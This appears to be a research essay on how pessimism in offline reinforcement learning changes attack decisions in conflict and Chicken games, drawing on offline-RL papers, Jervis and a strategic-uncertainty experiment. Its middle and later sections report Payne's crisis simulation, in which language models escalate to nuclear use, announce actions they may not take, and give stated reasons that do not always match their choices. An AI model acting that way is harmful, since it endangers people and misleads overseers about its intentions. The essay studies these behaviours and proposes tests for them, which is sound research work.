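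*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) deals with mixed interests in single-step games without that condition. Under unilateral coverage, a learner has to know the equilibrium to check whether its data are good enough to find it. The paper avoids this circularity by requiring the data to cover what happens when one player deviates from a reference policy while the others follow it. The designer knows the reference policy and can check this in advance. If that policy is for both sides to hold, the data must still include cases where one side attacks alone.

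Chen and Zhang also prove a 1/n rate, but their bound includes a factor of e^(ηm), where m is the number of players. For two players, this factor is about 7 when η = 1 and about 22,000 when η = 5. A small η keeps the factor small but gives the learner little freedom to depart from its reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 1, a player can change its odds of attacking by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A player whose reference policy attacks 95 percent of the time would still attack at least 87 percent of the time, whatever the record showed about its opponent.

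## Can the net effect on conflict be predicted?

A reference policy can keep an agent attacking regardless of what its data show about the opponent, so a designer can't predict whether an agent will attack just from knowing that it is conservative. The designer also has to know what the agent is pessimistic about, which game it is playing, which actions its data cover and how the other side responds.

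The table covers cases in which one agent becomes more pessimistic and both sides have the same payoffs. Each cell gives the change in the total number of attacks by the two sides. A question mark means the direction of the change depends on the sizes of the effects.

| What the agent does | Conflict game, rival doesn't react | Conflict game, rival reacts | Chicken, rival doesn't react | Chicken, rival reacts |
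|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalizes attacking more (record mostly of holding)** | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | ? |
| **Penalizes holding more (record mostly of attacks)** | More | More | More | ? |
| **Gives extra weight to an attack by the rival** | More | More | Fewer | ? |
| **Penalizes attacking and distrusts the rival** | ? | ? | Fewer | ? |
| **Dislikes risk in its total return** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

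The net effect on conflict is undetermined in half of the cells. In Chicken, a rival that responds to my behavior attacks more when I attack less. In the population used earlier, 38 percent on each side attack. A penalty of 1 on my side lowers its share of attackers to 29 percent and raises the rival's to 43 percent. The sum of the two shares falls in this case, but it would rise if the rival's share rose by more than my side's fell.

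In the conflict game, an agent that both penalizes attacking and distrusts its rival becomes more willing to attack if 4g(1 − q) is greater than b. Risk aversion in that game favours attacking when the uncertainty comes mainly from the rival, and holding when it comes mainly from the payoff of an attack.

Even where the table gives a definite sign, a prediction made at the end of training can turn out wrong.

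### When the opponents change

Offline training prepares an agent for the opponents in its recorded data. *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests what happens when an opponent behaves differently from the recordings. Tao Li and colleagues used a game in which three slow predators chase a faster prey. They recorded expert play by all four and trained new predators on the recordings. In the test, the prey mixed random moves into the policy it had followed in the recordings.

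The more randomly the prey moved, the lower the predators scored. The original policies, which had produced the recordings, scored even lower than the new ones. Moving at random is presumably a poor way to escape, so the predators probably did worse because the prey's behavior was unfamiliar, not because the prey was harder to catch.

As a remedy, Tao Li and colleagues train the agent to predict the opponent's next move and choose its own action based on that prediction. They report that this worked better than earlier offline methods against changed opponents.

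In the conflict game, a learner whose past rivals were peaceful would likewise keep holding against one that attacked 40 percent of the time. A designer could therefore correctly predict that the learner would hold and still be wrong to expect peace. An agent that forecasts from recent moves would notice the change, but it would also react to attacks that cluster by chance. If it used only the last five rounds, it would see two or more attacks about 8 percent of the time even from a rival that attacks 10 percent of the time, and it would then attack.

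More data of the same kind may not help much. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents on recordings of tasks such as foraging and moving warehouse shelves, then tested them on new tasks. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the score on new tasks by 3.2 on average. In the warehouse, more data from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on new ones levelled off. By analogy, a record of many kinds of rival might be more useful than a longer record of one kind. However, the experiment varied layouts and team sizes, not rivals' intentions.

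The same study compares conservative Q-learning with imitation of the record. The offline reinforcement learning methods generally performed better than imitation on new tasks, especially when the data were of mixed quality. In the foraging game, however, the conservative learner got worse as the number of training tasks grew, which Hidaoui and colleagues attribute to the large share of expert play in that record. All agents on a team received the same reward, so none could gain by harming a teammate. Testing the table of signs directly would require training conservative and ordinary learners on the same records of a game in which attacking can increase an agent's reward, and counting the attacks.

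### When rivals exploit visible caution

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts begin. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it doubts the other side's strength or resolve, so restraint makes an attack more likely. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each side's preparations frighten the other, so threats make war more likely. A policy that prevents war under one model can therefore cause it under the other.

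Suppose a penalty on attacking lowers my chance of attacking from 40 to 10 percent, and my rival knows it. A frightened rival, with the payoffs of the conflict game, attacks if it thinks my chance of attacking is above 25 percent, so my caution stops it from attacking. An opportunist, with the payoffs of Chicken, attacks if it thinks that chance is below about 29 percent, so my caution leads it to attack. If I don't know which kind of rival I face, visible caution reduces the risk of being attacked only if fewer than half of my possible rivals are opportunists. A smaller penalty that lowered my chance of attacking only to 27 percent could be the worst choice, because both kinds of rival would then attack.

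A simulation with language models produced behaviour of both kinds. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended action but could take a different one. Nine games had only a 40-turn cap, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

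Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. Payne argues that its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran for all 40 turns. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. In these games, the crisis stayed limited when both sides were cautious, but a cautious model lost when its opponent was not. However, each self-play result comes from a single game, and the two games used different scenarios.

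The rules also account for part of this result. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A restrained player would therefore lose to a more aggressive one even if the aggressive player had no opinion about the restrained player's character. The scoring did not reward peace. These rules may also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options that made concessions.

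Threats did not work well either. After one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, the other de-escalated only 14 or 18 percent of the time, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses.

Exploiting an opponent's caution is risky when that caution depends on circumstances. With deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games. In one, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns. Then, when it was losing and had little time left, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive based on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

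### Distrust that nobody tests

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes. As Tao Li and colleagues explain, this is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. An agent can be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, because it never sees the result.

Suppose the conflict game repeats every year, each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and my rival copies whatever I did the year before. I believe it will always attack, so I attack every year, and it attacks every year in reply. My forecast is always correct, and my discounted total is −10. If I always held from now on, I would lose 4 in the first year, because the rival would still be copying my last attack, and earn 3 every year after that, for a discounted total of 23. I could discover this by holding for one year, which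 would lose me 3 points more than attacking, but I believe I would learn nothing from it.

A learner without a model of its rival can keep attacking even when the rival always holds. In the earlier example of conservative Q-learning with a warlike record, the learner values holding at 1.2 instead of 3, so it attacks and earns 2 each time. It updates an action's value only after taking that action, so it never corrects the 1.2. The rival holds round after round, but the learner can't use those rounds to work out what holding would earn.

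An agent that modelled the rival would learn that q was close to 0 and would hold. But a model learned from the same experience would not help against the rival that copies the agent, because that rival shows restraint only after the agent does.

Doubt about attacking can last in the same way, because an agent that never attacks doesn't find out whether an attack would have benefited it. But if this doubt is mistaken, the mistake keeps the agent peaceful.

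In one scenario in Payne's simulation, each leader received a warning that the other was about to launch a nuclear strike. When Claude played against Gemini, it did not escalate on the first turn because it judged the intelligence too uncertain to act on. Gemini de-escalated in response, though Claude then gradually escalated and won. When Gemini played against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. Again, each pairing played only one game, but Claude's initial restraint produced evidence against the warning, which neither side would have obtained by attacking.

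### What does further training do to the penalties?

Many developers first train an agent on a fixed record and then let it keep learning from its own experience, a step called *online fine-tuning*. This ought to correct excessive pessimism, but *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often disappoints, partly because an agent that learned to avoid unfamiliar actions explores too little.

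The count-based penalty c/√n shows the effect. Take the earlier record of 5 holds and 95 attacks, with c = 3.

| Further experience | Penalty on holding | Penalty on attacking | Attacks if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.34 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| **900 rounds of the agent's own choices** | 1.34 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| **20 rounds in which the designer makes it hold** | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

When the agent chooses its own actions, it always attacks. This shrinks the penalty on attacking but not the penalty on holding, so the agent becomes slightly more inclined to attack. Twenty rounds of enforced holding help far more than 900 rounds of the agent's own choices. At q = 0.1, six rounds of enforced holding would be just enough for the agent to choose holding by itself.

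A designer might instead give unfamiliar actions a bonus. This helps the agent with the warlike record, which will now try holding. But an agent with 95 holds and 5 attacks becomes more aggressive. With a penalty, it attacked only if q was above 0.51. With a bonus of the same size, its threshold is just below 0, so it attacks even a peaceful rival to find out what happens. At q = 0.1 it would stop after six attacks if the rival's behaviour and the payoffs stayed the same, but in a real conflict the first attack might change both.

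The best degree of caution also depends on whether the task changes after training. One experiment in the same paper compared four policies, ranging from one that maximized predicted reward to one that minimized uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the most reward when the task stayed the same, while the most optimistic earned the most when the rewards and the workings of the environment changed. The paper reports the same reversal in four controlled settings.

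Its proposed method keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them at each step according to the current state. The tests involved single agents without opponents. If an agent in a conflict worked this way, its penalty on attacking could change at each step, so a measurement taken before deployment would not describe the penalty during the conflict.

### Fear and ambition in stated reasons

A designer who doesn't know which kind of pessimism an agent has could ask it. Language models can give reasons for their choices, and researchers have put them in simulated crises for several years. According to Payne, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. He also describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly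 more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and were very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

In Payne's own simulation, the models first assessed the situation, then predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose their own. Payne could compare the predictions with what the opponent did, so they give a rough measure of opponent pessimism. The escalation scale runs from −95 to 1,000.

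| Model | Average error in predicting the opponent | Share of games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 points too high | 86% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 55 points too high | 79% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 43 points too low | 64% |

Payne suggests that Gemini's overestimates may explain its aggression. But Claude, whose predictions were almost unbiased, reached the nuclear level in more games than Gemini. If the predictions reflect the models' actual expectations, a model can escalate often without overestimating its opponent's aggression. The comparison is rough because the models did not all face the same opponents and deadlines equally often.

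The models gave several types of reasons. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, they wrote about opportunity in every game, and Claude argued that a chance to gain might not come again. These reasons were based on expected gain. In the scenario with the warning of a nuclear strike, Gemini wrote that its window for preemptive action was closing, a reason based on expected attack. GPT-5.2, one turn from losing a contest over mineral deposits, wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." In the conflict game, this corresponds to a low value for holding, as in a preventive war.

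Many of these reasons repeat the instructions. Claude attributed the remark about a passing opportunity to the scenario. In the warning scenario, each leader read that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that whoever struck first would probably survive. A player that believed this would put q close to 1 and attack even if it weren't pessimistic. GPT-5.2's fear of defeat was also accurate, because the side with less territory at the deadline lost everything. The instructions don't explain everything, since Claude read the same warning as Gemini and held back at first, but they make it hard to separate a model's own tendency from the effect of the scenario.

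It is also uncertain whether the models' stated reasons caused their choices. Payne had each model write its assessment and prediction before it chose, and gave it that text when it chose, so the reasons can't be excuses made up afterward. He adds that Claude's actions in every game matched its stated limit, which was to threaten a strategic nuclear strike but not carry one out. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as deteriorating and did little about it. Claude once wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, and escalated sharply in the same turn.

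A model's stating its reasons before its action does not show that the reasons affected its choice. An experimenter could test this by replacing the model's prediction about its opponent with a more peaceful one before the model chooses. If the action stayed the same, the model's stated fear of the opponent would be a poor guide to why it attacks.

Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the simulation can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

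### How experiments separate distrust from dislike of risk

Choices can reveal attitudes that people can't or won't describe. But a person who avoids depending on a partner may distrust the partner, dislike risk or dislike not knowing the odds. In the experiment with the grandmother and the game theorist, Eichberger and colleagues assumed a dislike of ambiguity. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, developed a way to measure these attitudes separately.

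They used two games in which a player chooses between a safer action, which pays 20 or 15 euros, and a riskier one, which pays 25 or 5. In the *stag hunt*, each action pays its higher amount if the partner chooses the same action. It is a game of complements with the same structure as the conflict game, where holding is the riskier action. In the *market-entry game*, each action pays its higher amount if the partner chooses the opposite action, so it is a game of substitutes like Chicken.

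The 228 participants in Berlin, mostly students, saw the same pairs of payoffs in three forms. In one, a computer picked the payoff with a probability they knew. In another, they didn't know the probability. In the third, a game, another participant's choice determined the payoff. For each, they stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead. In the games, they also estimated how many of ten other participants would choose each action.

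Suppose someone thinks her partner will cooperate with probability 0.7, but she values the game less than a lottery with known odds of 0.7. Her dislike of risk can't be the reason, since the lottery is just as risky. To find the reason, Bruttel and colleagues asked participants to price the action they had chosen and, separately, the other action. Someone who simply dislikes depending on other people will give both actions a low price. Someone who is pessimistic about her partner will give her chosen action a low price and the other a high one, because a partner's move that lowers the payoff from one action raises the payoff from the other.

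Most participants were pessimistic in the stag hunt and optimistic in the market-entry game. The table leaves out participants who gave inconsistent answers. The median is for the amount that each participant in effect added to the stated probability of the better outcome.

| | Median shift in probability | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown odds** | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| **Stag hunt** | −0.065 | 41 | 73 |
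| **Market entry** | +0.214 | 92 | 26 |

The medians in both games differ significantly from zero. Bruttel and colleagues found no general dislike of depending on other people. In the conflict game, a shift of 0.065 would lower the threshold for attacking from 0.25 to about 0.19, which would change the decisions only of people who already thought an attack fairly likely.

In the market-entry game, people were optimistic about whichever action they had chosen, and about 80 percent had chosen the safer one. Their optimism therefore doesn't mean that they were eager to take the riskier action.

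The method has weaknesses. It excluded 102 of the 228 participants, many because they put a higher price on the action they had rejected than on the one they had chosen. That rule tends to remove pessimists. With nearly everyone included, the medians were −0.133 and +0.104, so the directions stayed the same but the sizes changed a good deal. Tests of averages instead of medians gave less consistent results. In the smaller sample, the pessimism in the stag hunt did not differ significantly from the attitude to unknown odds, so it may have had little to do with the partner being human.

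### A matching test for trained agents

The same method would work for trained agents, and an experimenter has more control over them than over people. The experimenter could first script the opponent to attack at a set rate, whatever the agent does, and vary how uncertain the payoff of attacking is. Next, the experimenter could fix the payoffs and vary how often the opponent attacked in the record the agent sees. Finally, the experimenter could replace the opponent with a random device that has the same odds.

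The table gives the predictions for the conflict game. The agent attacks when the share of attacks in the record is higher than the number shown. In the middle column, the payoff of every attack rises or falls by 3 points with equal probability.

| Agent | Opponent, exact payoffs | Opponent, uncertain payoff of attacking | Random device, exact payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pessimism** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
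| **Fixed penalty of 0.6 on attacking** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Penalty of a fifth of the payoff's swing** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| **Distrust, g = 0.1** | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| **Risk aversion, β = 0.2** | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Each agent has a different pattern across the columns, although some agents behave alike in any single column. A learner without a model of its opponent would give the same result in the first and last columns. Lengthening the record without changing the share of attacks would also distinguish a fixed g from distrust that comes from limited evidence.

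With language models, the experimenter should also give the actions neutral names. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human preferences, though he can't confirm it from outside the company. A model that avoids any action called an attack might behave differently when the same action is called option B.

The random device is especially useful for testing an agent whose two kinds of pessimism cancel out. With g = 0.1 and a fixed penalty of 0.3 on attacking, an agent switches to attacking an opponent at 0.25, the same point as an agent with no pessimism. Against the random device it switches at about 0.33, so the test reveals the penalty. If the stakes doubled and the penalty stayed the same, the agent would switch to attacking an opponent at about 0.21.
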